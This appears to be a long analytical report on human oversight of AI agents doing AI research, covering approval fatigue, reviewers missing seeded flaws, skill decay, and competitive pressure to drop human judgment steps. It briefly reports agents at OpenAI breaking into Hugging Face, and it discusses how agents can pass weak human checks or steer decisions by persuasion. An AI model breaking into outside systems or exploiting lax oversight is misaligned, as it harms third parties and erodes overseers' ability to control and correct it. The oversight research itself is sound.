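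Workload is one cause. Mitchell and colleagues point out that someone working with an agent has to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. After enough permission requests from the agent, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue. They rely on quicker signs of quality instead. Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. Other people take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. These shortcuts save time and often work, but an agent can write a fluent plan for a bad experiment.

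Another cause is that reviewers come to trust an agent that is usually right. Suppose a careful check takes half an hour and would catch any error. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, the reviewer spends 50 hours checking for every error they find. If the agent improves until one in 1,000 is wrong, that rises to 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Few people stay alert for that long without finding anything, and a manager may reasonably wonder whether the checks are worth the time. This may help explain why people given the better AI in the recruiting experiment read résumés less carefully.

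A third cause is anchoring, the pull of a suggestion that people see before they form their own view. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people made decisions about defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened their racial disparity. The same work mentions a 2020 study in which dermatologists' accuracy fell when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

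A suggestion can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. With AI available, people almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, but nearly twice as confident. It made no difference whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. The researchers used only questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, so these figures don't show how much harm AI does in ordinary use. The finding still matters for human judgment steps, because many of them come at points where the best answer is that nobody knows yet and the team should run another experiment.

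Making people answer for their decisions seems to help. In the 1996 study, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. However, careful people may both check more and feel more accountable. Marcoccia and colleagues give stronger evidence because they changed the incentives. When they rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, people sought and followed the AI's advice less and answered more accurately. They also declined to answer more often, though they still declined far less often than people without AI.

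A company can copy those incentives only where it eventually learns the right answer, and it seldom learns whether a research lead chose the right project. Holding the lead accountable may then encourage them to have a convincing justification ready, and the participants in the deference trial got their justifications from the agent.

### How people approve agents' work

People who use coding agents approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can set it to approve all actions automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Some of this rise may come from people who dislike the approval requests and change the setting once they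 know how, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted agents more from the start.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method rather than a loss of oversight, because people stop approving every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and overseeing the agent this way may well be a better use of attention.

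But people can interrupt only when they notice a problem. Anthropic reports that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A stuck program is easy to notice, but if an agent tests a filter on the wrong benchmark and nothing looks wrong, the user has no reason to interrupt. The interruption rate is therefore good evidence that people are present and paying some attention, but weak evidence that they would catch a hidden flaw.

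Oversight also seems to be lighter on harder work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's explanation is that nobody can approve every step of a task with thousands of steps. These figures are from early 2026 and rely on Claude's classification of what happened. A person may also have reviewed the finished work somewhere Anthropic couldn't see.

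Agents also stop to consult people, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, is to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic counts these pauses as a form of oversight, and they give the user a chance to object. But the agent writes the options, and if it recommends one, the user is in much the same position as the analysts in the deference trial.

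### Not looking, not being able to tell, and being persuaded

An approval can fail in three ways, all of which are often called rubber-stamping. The approver may not look at the work, may look at it without being able to tell whether it is sound, or may understand it well enough but adopt the agent's view because the agent argued for it. A company that only records approvals can't tell which of these happened. If 98 of an agent's 100 proposals are good, a careful approver and one who never opens the files will both approve about 98 or more.

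*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment that separates some of these failures. People supervised AI agents on tasks in which the researchers had planted a "seeded flaw" that produced no visible error. In one task, the program handled refunds wrongly. Testing a payment followed by an equal refund would have shown a nonzero balance. The researchers tracked what people did in 71 such cases.

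| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person did not check the risks that mattered for the task | 31 |
| The person checked plausible risks unrelated to the flaw | 5 |
| The person produced evidence of the flaw but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The person recognised the flaw but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| The person found and fixed the flaw | 26 |

People therefore fixed the flaw in 37% of cases. Most failures came early, because people hadn't tested the relevant part of the program. But few had accepted the agent's work without checking it, and in the first of the study's two rounds, people did some additional checking in 92% of cases. More often, they checked the wrong thing, so they would have looked diligent in a log of their activity. Once people had evidence that revealed the flaw, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases.

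As with the fake bug fixes, evidence about research is often less clear than a balance that should be zero. Shenoy and colleagues' reviewers fully identified a smaller share of the faults planted in safety research. This suggests that reviewers' inability to recognize faults is a larger part of the problem there than in the refund task, although the two studies used different faults and reviewers.

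Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on safety-related tasks, some made with an AI's help and some without. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, reports that people working alone corrected 36.7% of the AI's errors, while people with help corrected 20.6%. The unaided reviewers missed 63.3% of the errors with no AI to persuade them, either because they couldn't tell or because they weren't trying very hard. With help, the share of missed errors rose by 16.1 percentage points, which is roughly the part that persuasion could explain.

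This loss did not show up in overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without help and 61.7% or 64.5% with help, depending on the assistant. Suppose the AI was right about 70 of every 100 items. People alone would have judged about 51 of those 70 correctly, and 11 of the other 30. With the less successful assistant, they would have judged 56 of the 70 and 6 of the 30 correctly. Both totals are 62, but people with the assistant would have corrected about half as many of the AI's errors. A company that measured only its approvers' overall accuracy would see no change, even though they had become much worse at catching the AI's errors, which is what it most needs them to do.

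The three failures need different tests. Records of which files an approver opened can show that the approver did not look. Seeded flaws can show that the approver looked but couldn't tell, provided the flaws resemble real ones. Neither test works well when the agent persuades an approver about a judgment call because, as KIberblick points out, a review that looks for errors has nothing to find when both options are defensible. An approver could catch every seeded flaw while the agent's preferences determined which experiments the company ran. To detect this, the company would have to compare what approvers choose before and after seeing the agent's recommendation, or vary the recommendation at random, as the deference trial did.

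## Whether people who judge AI research still understand it

One argument for human judgment steps is that people who make research decisions learn what their company is building. But the people who make those decisions today also spent years writing code, running experiments and working out why some failed. If agents take over that work, people could keep making the decisions but lose the knowledge they need to make them well.

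### What automation leaves to people

This is the "irony of automation" that Mitchell and colleagues cite. Bainbridge (1983) described it in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the people who operate industrial processes. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer can't automate. The operators have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Because the machine handles the routine work, they get little practice before they face the hardest situations.

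Experienced operators move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot, correct and overshoot again. Bainbridge warned that an expert who spends long enough only monitoring a process may become inexperienced again.

A research lead is in a similar position if agents build the web-page filter, train the small models and write the memo. The lead steps in when the results conflict, and a lead who knows the forum threads only from memos would have to start reading them then. Having already read a few hundred would help, because the lead might remember seeing benchmark questions in them.

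Bainbridge's point that skills decay without use applies most clearly to physical skills, and a researcher's knowledge may fade more slowly than an operator's manual skill. But methods in AI research change within months, while a chemical plant can stay much the same for years, so a researcher can fall behind without forgetting anything.

### An experiment on learning with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them do a task. They recruited 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience, who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

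According to InfoQ (2026), people who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while the others averaged 67%. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about one in 100 experiments. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

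The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a supervisor most needs when an agent's code goes wrong. The typical person without AI ran into three errors during the task, while the typical AI user ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think people learned the library by fixing those errors.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users by how they had used the assistant.

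| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
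| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. So AI may do little harm to learning when people use it to understand the work. The overall gap between people with and without AI comes from random assignment, but people chose how to use AI, and those who asked good questions may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio.

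The experiment lasted about an hour and tested how people learn something new, so it can't show how quickly an experienced researcher forgets. Participants were also told to work as fast as they could and had no reason to remember Trio afterwards. Shen and Tamkin plausibly expect agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because people using agents don't even have to work out what to ask, but they didn't test this.

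### More code and fewer comments

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for signs of declining attention in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that do AI research. Programmers submit each set of changes as a pull request, which colleagues can review and comment on before it joins the shared code. Bodkin and colleagues compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They identified AI-written changes from traces that coding tools leave, such as a signature in the commit message, and found them in about 17% of pull requests by the end of the second period. Many tools leave no trace, so the true share is probably higher.

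The median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, but the number of comments they left on these per 1,000 lines reviewed fell from 4.0 in early 2024 to 1.8 in June 2026. The rate was 1.4 for pull requests with a trace of AI.

The rate was lowest, at 0.8, for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. Bodkin and colleagues call these accounts "fleet operators" and exclude them from the other figures. They chose the accounts by volume alone, so the figures for fleet operators don't show how people treat AI-written code in particular. Such accounts also received less than half as many comments per line as others in early 2024.

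A fall in comments per line can mean that reviewers write fewer comments or that each change is longer. The monthly totals that Bodkin and colleagues publish make it possible to separate the two. For an average reviewed change with no trace of AI:

early 2024: 366 lines × 4.0 comments per 1,000 lines ≈ 1.5 comments

June 2026: 603 lines × 1.8 comments per 1,000 lines ≈ 1.1 comments

Reviewers therefore left about a quarter fewer comments on each change, and comments per line fell mostly because changes got longer. Changes that showed signs of AI use also received about 1.1 comments each.

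Whether this is a problem depends on what the extra lines are. The count includes automatically generated files, which few people would read closely. Reviewers may also comment less because the code is better, or because an AI reviewer has already pointed out the obvious faults. Someone can understand a change completely without commenting on it, or comment on a variable's name without understanding anything else. Bodkin and colleagues accept that the comment rate doesn't establish how well people understand the code, whether it falls or stays steady. Their data are better evidence that reviewers are spreading their attention over more code.

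People inside the companies describe the loss more directly. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that "human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive, and that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that people still read the code one or one and a half model generations ago, but staff now have to ask one copy of a model to read another's output. The Anthropic employee who loses track of their own work when everything breaks feels that "nothing I do matters" on good days.

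These are a few people's impressions, and Selsam's come from a statement about the risks of AI. But they fit Bainbridge's account well, especially the Anthropic employee's, because that person noticed the gap in their understanding only when something failed.

### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every job overseeing AI has a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", a minimum level of understanding below which oversight is empty. A person below it can still approve or reject work but can't tell when to do which. Above it, the person can do three things without the AI's help:

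- find errors in work that looks plausible
- rebuild the reasoning behind the work, under time pressure, when something goes wrong
- recognise when the evidence is too weak to go ahead, and stop or ask someone else

Lin and colleagues argue that being good at one of these can't make up for being unable to do another. They don't ask people to be able to do the whole job by hand. A software engineer, for example, may forget the details of a programming language but has to know what the program assumes and how it could fail.

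Falling below the threshold is also different from automation bias. A reviewer who questions every suggestion today can still fall below it after a few years without working anything out alone. More reliable AI may speed this up, because people get fewer failures to learn from.

Lin and colleagues say that understanding can decline for a long time without visible harm, and that oversight then collapses suddenly when something unusual happens. They report no experiment showing such a collapse and give no threshold for any particular job. A calculation suggests why the decline in oversight might be steep. Suppose a person must get five steps right to trace a fault. If they manage each step 95% of the time, they find the fault 77% of the time (0.95⁵). At 80% per step they find it 33% of the time, and at 60% only 8%. In this example, a moderate loss of skill greatly reduces the chance of finding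 the fault, but there is no single point at which oversight stops working.

A company could measure the abilities themselves. For software engineers, Lin and colleagues suggest planting a bug and asking them to diagnose it without AI, or having them trace the causes of a past incident. To find a threshold, the company would have to learn how test scores relate to success in real emergencies. It would need to do this separately for each kind of job, and serious emergencies are too rare to provide much evidence. A pass mark would probably have to be a judgment about acceptable risk, as in a driving test.

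### Judgments that change from week to week

Testing people's judgment of research ideas is harder than testing whether they can find a bug, because even well-informed researchers don't always rate the same idea the same way. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in their own fields in two sessions, typically about three weeks apart. Each session included six AI-generated ideas and one written by a person. The human-written idea was the same in both sessions, but the researchers didn't know it would return.

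Their ratings of it rose by an average of 0.44 points on a ten-point scale. That could easily be chance, so the evidence for a general drift is weak, despite the paper's title. There is better evidence that individuals were inconsistent. The agreement between their two ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same rating twice. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points to show with confidence that the person's opinion had changed.

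If rating errors are independent, a researcher would put two ideas that truly differ by one point in the wrong order about a third of the time. A company that retested its research leads on old proposals would therefore struggle to tell lost understanding from ordinary inconsistency. Questions with known answers, such as why an earlier experiment failed, would be a better test.

The study had no control group, so it can't show that reading AI-generated ideas changed anyone's standards. But it shows a risk in training AI on researchers' preferences. Zhang and colleagues used the first ratings to adjust a system that picked ideas for the second round. Its picks seemed better, but the gain disappeared once they accounted for the change in ratings of the human-written idea.

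### Directing research without reading the code

Researchers have always relied on work they didn't check. A biologist trusts the company that made the microscope, and a physicist cites papers without repeating the experiments. *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta et al., 2026) describes how scientists use peer review, citations and a journal's reputation to decide what to trust. The director of a large laboratory reads almost none of its code but is still considered in charge. On this view, engineers who give Claude a goal and let it choose the method have become directors, and the fall in code review is no more worrying than a manager not reading every email.

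This is a good reason not to equate understanding with reading code. Not everyone has to understand everything, either. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose require only that each important part have someone on the team who can explain it.

But a laboratory director relies on people who understand the details, and can question them separately. If agents wrote the code, ran the experiment and summarised the results, there may be no such person. The director can question the agents, whose records may be more complete than any colleague's memory, but has no independent way to check their answers. Mitchell and colleagues argue that having a human in the loop helps only if the human can "independently see into the loop".

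Directors also usually did the detailed work themselves when they were younger. They can often tell when a result is too good to be true because they once produced such a result themselves.

How much a person has to understand therefore depends on what they decide. The table applies Lin and colleagues' idea to the main human roles in AI research.

| Role | What the person has to understand | What they can usually leave to agents |
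|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | What the company wants to achieve, what it has already tried and why that failed | Writing code and running experiments |
| Interpreting results | How the measurement works, how much it varies by chance and what else could explain the result | Most of the computing infrastructure |
| Deciding what to build on | Which models, data and graders went into the candidate, what nobody has tested and how hard the choice would be to undo | Experiments that had no influence on the candidate |
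| Taking over when something breaks | How the parts work together, well enough to find a fault without the agents | Parts that the team can switch off and replace |

The director comparison works best for choosing the problem. It works less well for interpreting results, because a detail such as how the grader counts a fixed bug can reverse the conclusion. It works worst for taking over in an emergency.

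### How new researchers could learn to judge

Today's senior researchers can draw on what they learned before agents did most of the work. New researchers may not get the same experience, because agents can now do much of the simple debugging that new employees used to start with. Thais and colleagues report that some heads of academic research groups are considering replacing trainees with AI, which would remove the mentoring that teaches trainees to judge research.

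Some of that mentoring happens through small requests for help. One Anthropic employee recalls that asking a colleague to get a script running used to create "a little debt, a little mutual awareness", and that Claude now handles such requests faster, but creates neither. A junior researcher who takes a broken experiment to Claude probably gets it working sooner, but doesn't hear a senior colleague say that the experiment was a bad idea.

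Agents could also help people acquire taste. If an agent can build in a week an experiment that used to take a junior researcher three months, the researcher can choose a dozen experiments in those three months and see how each turns out, which is much more practice at choosing. The researcher would learn little if the agent also proposed the experiments and explained the results, so they would have to write down a choice and a prediction before asking the agent. Lin and colleagues similarly recommend that people state their aims and assumptions before the AI answers. Nobody seems to have tested whether this produces better research leaders, and even with practice on small experiments, researchers would still be slow to learn whether a whole line of research was worth pursuing.

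New researchers probably also need to do some work without agents, including the debugging that seemed to teach people most about Trio. A ban alone may not be enough. In an early trial of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning.

It may be easier to get people to ask questions about what the AI has written. The two programmers who did this after the assistant wrote their code took four and a half minutes longer than those who only handed over the task, and scored more than twice as high on the quiz. Two people are far too few to show that the questions raised their scores, but a company could repeat the comparison with its own new staff, randomly assigning who asks questions and testing everyone again after several months.

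## Competitive pressure to drop human steps, and proposals to resist it jointly

Every human judgment step takes time that a rival may decide not to spend, including having new researchers debug without agents or question an agent until they understand its code. How much these steps slow a company down depends on what else in its research is slow.

### What a human step costs

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the other parts come to take up most of the time. If human judgment takes a share *h* of a project's time and agents make the rest *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

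1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*).

Suppose judgment takes 10% of the time and agents do the other 90% twenty times as fast:

1 / (0.10 + 0.90/20) ≈ 6.9

Judgment was a tenth of the old project and is more than two thirds of the new one. If the company now hands half of that judgment to agents, who are twenty times as fast at it too, the gain rises to

1 / (0.05 + 0.95/20) ≈ 10.3

Cutting that much human work would have shortened the project by about 5% before the company had agents, but now it makes the company about 50% faster. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that each step a company hands over brings a larger speed-up than the last, so holding back means giving up more and more speed.

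That is true only if nothing else is slow. Suppose instead that 40% of the original time goes on waiting for computing, which agents can't shorten, 10% on human judgment, and 50% on work that agents do twenty times as fast:

with the human steps: 1 / (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.50/20) ≈ 1.9

without them: 1 / (0.40 + 0.50/20) ≈ 2.35

Keeping the human steps makes this company 19% slower. In the first example, keeping them lowers the gain by 69%, from 22 to 6.9.

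Real limits on computing are less rigid than this, since a researcher who can't run ten experiments may find a way to learn the same thing from three. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by an AI safety research organisation, gives a rough model that allows for it:

pace of research = (speed of labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

If staff work four times as fast with the same computing power, research goes about 2.1 times as fast. Redwood estimates that a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs rather than research, so overall AI progress goes about 1.75 times as fast.

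In this model, raising the speed of labour from 6.9 to 22 by dropping the human steps would make research about 90% faster. Redwood is unsure of the exponents, and over the range it finds plausible, the speedup runs from about 40% to 130%. Even the low end is a considerable temptation to drop the steps, but a company can't tell how much its human steps slow its research without knowing where it falls in that range.

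### What slows AI companies now

Anthropic reports, in a passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote, that Claude sessions "amount to around 80% idly waiting for human input". Removing all that waiting could let a session finish in a fifth of the time, but it wouldn't necessarily speed up the whole project as much. An engineer with five sessions open may be busy all day while each of them waits 80% of the time, and a session left open overnight waits for hours with little effect on the work. The figure is good evidence that human attention is scarcer than agents, but it doesn't separate waits for a judgment from waits for a password or a routine permission.

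Code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and the company also describes an explosion of new ideas, tools and simulations, far more than it can pursue. More AI reviewers might relieve the review bottleneck, but the limited capacity to pursue ideas bears more directly on who sets the direction of research. If there is too little computing to try all the ideas, letting agents choose among them would save only the time people spend choosing.

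Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Amdahl's argument would predict this result for a company that has sped up writing code and little else. At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless much changed in a few weeks or they were based on different measures.

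METR found an acceleration at Anthropic, to roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much human decisions were slowing the company down.

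*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the 80%. A company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy more computing for their experiments, because otherwise they would only wait longer for results. If Anthropic did this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half under Redwood's formula. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computing as the explanation, but computing for experiments is a separate quantity. The argument's weakness is that it infers Anthropic's purchases from its incentives, without a record of what it bought.

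Whatever the cause, Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while people kept the most consequential approvals. If those approvals and other human judgments took 10% of the time before, they take 20% now, and dropping them would make the company 25% faster. At five times the old pace, they would take half the time, and dropping them would double the company's speed. The pressure to drop them is therefore likely to be moderate now and to grow as the rest of the work gets faster.

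### Keeping a costly step alone

Suppose a company leads an equally capable rival by three months, and keeps its human steps while the rival drops them. The lead is gone after about 16 months in the example with 40% of the time spent waiting for computing, and after little more than four months in the example with no waiting. The rival then builds the most capable models without human steps, and the first company's caution protects only its own products.

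Anthropic argues that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who the front-runner is, and could make everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. The stakes are higher if a lead is self-reinforcing. Pistillo and colleagues quote a May 2026 paper in which Anthropic expects that, once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

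A hypothetical example with invented numbers illustrates the incentive to drop human steps. Two companies are in a race that is worth 100 to the winner. If both keep their human steps or both drop them, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one drops them, its chance rises to 80%. Each company that drops them also makes accidents more likely, which lowers each company's expected payoff by 20 because the public and the government may blame the whole industry. The table shows the first company's expected payoff.

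| | Rival keeps its human steps | Rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its human steps | 50 | 20 − 20 = 0 |
| Company drops them | 80 − 20 = 60 | 50 − 40 = 10 |

Each side does better by dropping the human steps, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop them and end up with 10 each, when they could have had 50 each by keeping them.

One reply is that errors and incidents also take time, mainly from the company that causes them. If a company that drops the steps loses an extra 15 to repeated training runs and emergency investigations, the bottom row falls to 45 and −5, and keeping the steps becomes the better choice in both columns. With these numbers, any extra loss above 10 is enough.

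*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training on its latest models after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expects AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If so, a company that understands its agents well could move faster than one that has to keep stopping to investigate them.

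But developers are harmed only by faults that come to light. A flaw that passes unnoticed from one model to the next may not harm its developer for years, and part of the harm from the break-in fell on Hugging Face. Self-interest therefore gives a company less reason to keep the steps that guard against hidden or distant harm than those that prevent visible failures.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes another way to counter competitive pressure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, the other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source on his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible. It works only for practices that recruits can see, and they can't easily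 see whether a research lead reads the evidence before approving a run.

### A wait before each new model helps build the next

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pistillo and colleagues count 1,386 signatories. Because the letter asks for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown, people who disagree about when to use those means could all sign it.

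Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) goes further, arguing that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. The November essay proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general.

Under the speed limit, a company that has trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and has postponed pre-training its next model from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security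 work, where they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The newspaper interprets the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals, which fits what the table suggests a company would do on its own.

A 60-day wait sets a company back by much less than 60 days, because agents built on the previous model keep working. If the new model would have made research 30% faster, the company does in 60 days what would have taken 46 with the new model, so it loses 14 days. These losses add up over successive models. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by 126 days in total, and 14-day waits by 37 days.

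For nearer milestones, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Lifland's model suggests that the six-week delay in pre-training gains only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both sets of estimates come from models by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their agreement only weakly confirms them.

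These delays are short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei, as quoted by Gould and Bostock, thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. Lifland would also prefer a longer wait, but thinks the experiment is worth having as practice.

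A waiting period protects human judgment only indirectly. It gives people two weeks or three months to test a model before it starts writing training data and grading its successor, but it doesn't require them to use the time well, and afterwards the model gets the same work as its predecessor. Its one advantage over an approval step is that the delay takes effect even if the reviewers notice nothing. Anthropic's version covers only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so its safety researchers could use the new model first. That would help keep safety research from falling behind if the company can separate the two kinds of research, but some work, such as building a better grader for reinforcement learning, could count as either.

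Work also moves to whatever a restriction leaves alone. OpenAI's data on a restriction it set itself show that Astra-class computing, meaning computing on models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, fell by 59.2%, and that growth elsewhere offset about 85% of the decline. If Astra-class computing stood at 100 units before, then

fall: 59.2 units

growth elsewhere: 0.85 × 59.2 ≈ 50.3 units

net fall: about 8.9 units.

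Some of that growth might have happened without the restriction, since agent use was already rising. An hour of computing on a weaker model may also be less useful to a researcher, so the loss of research could be larger than the loss of computing. Even so, the data support Gould and Bostock's reason for expecting a modest delay. They also suggest that a rule requiring human judgment should apply to a kind of decision, such as adopting a new dataset, regardless of which model prepared it. If a company needed human approval only for its newest model's work, it could avoid the requirement by using the previous model.

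Lifland would rather limit the computing that companies may spend on AI research, and Tadepalli thinks the evidence on acceleration supports such limits. Such a cap would also reduce the speed a company loses by keeping human steps. If it doubled the waits for computing in the earlier example, that loss would fall from 19% to 11%. Companies would then have less to gain by dropping the steps, even if no law required them.

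### Reports to the government and bills in Congress

The reporting standard that Pistillo and colleagues propose would slow research very little. Companies would report, for example, how much computing agents can use on experiments without asking anyone, and how much time passes between an agent's action and a person's remedy, which was about two hours and 48 minutes in the DNS incident at OpenAI. A sudden increase in that time would be a sign to officials that the human reviewers were overwhelmed. Independent assessors would check the figures.

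Such reports could ease the pressure to drop human steps by showing each company that the others had kept theirs. But Pistillo and colleagues would let companies report in confidence, so rivals and recruits would learn nothing unless the government shared some of the information. Publishing a short list of the decisions each company reserves for humans would reveal few technical secrets and make Amodei's competition for recruits more realistic.

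Several bills before Congress bear on self-improving AI. The table draws on Pistillo and colleagues' references to them.

| Bill | Introduced | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate, September 2025 | Have an Energy Department programme test advanced AI and recommend ways to contain it |
| FRONTIER Act | House, July 2026 | Require companies to have safety frameworks, and give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers |
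| AI Kill Switch Act | House, July 2026 | Give the Secretary of Homeland Security emergency powers |
| Rep. George Whitesides's bill | House, August 2026 | Monitor AI systems that improve themselves |

These provisions would give the government information, or the power to step in when something has gone wrong. None of them, as described, would require a person to make any particular research decision. Pistillo and colleagues also find that existing and proposed laws mostly don't require companies to disclose how much work they have handed over to AI. An emergency power is of little use if officials don't know that a company's agents have begun to choose their own experiments. California may act on disclosure sooner, since a state agency there recommended in November 2026 that companies be required to report their levels of automation, as Anthropic now does voluntarily.

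### Capture, rivals abroad and cheating

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that established companies ask for rules that they can afford to follow but smaller competitors can't. Scientific American reports similar suspicions about an earlier Anthropic call for a pause, made days after the company filed confidentially to sell shares. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the big companies were all joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement.

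The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost about the same for a small developer as for a large one, so they are a greater burden on the small one. But a waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's does, helps companies that are catching up, because they would not have to wait. A suspicious motive doesn't make a proposal bad, though it is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the details.

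Others doubt that rivals would join in. Scientific American quotes one person as saying that "Elon Musk would never slow down". According to Axios, Musk has since backed Amodei's September call, as have the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but supporting the call doesn't require a company to change anything until there is a rule to follow.

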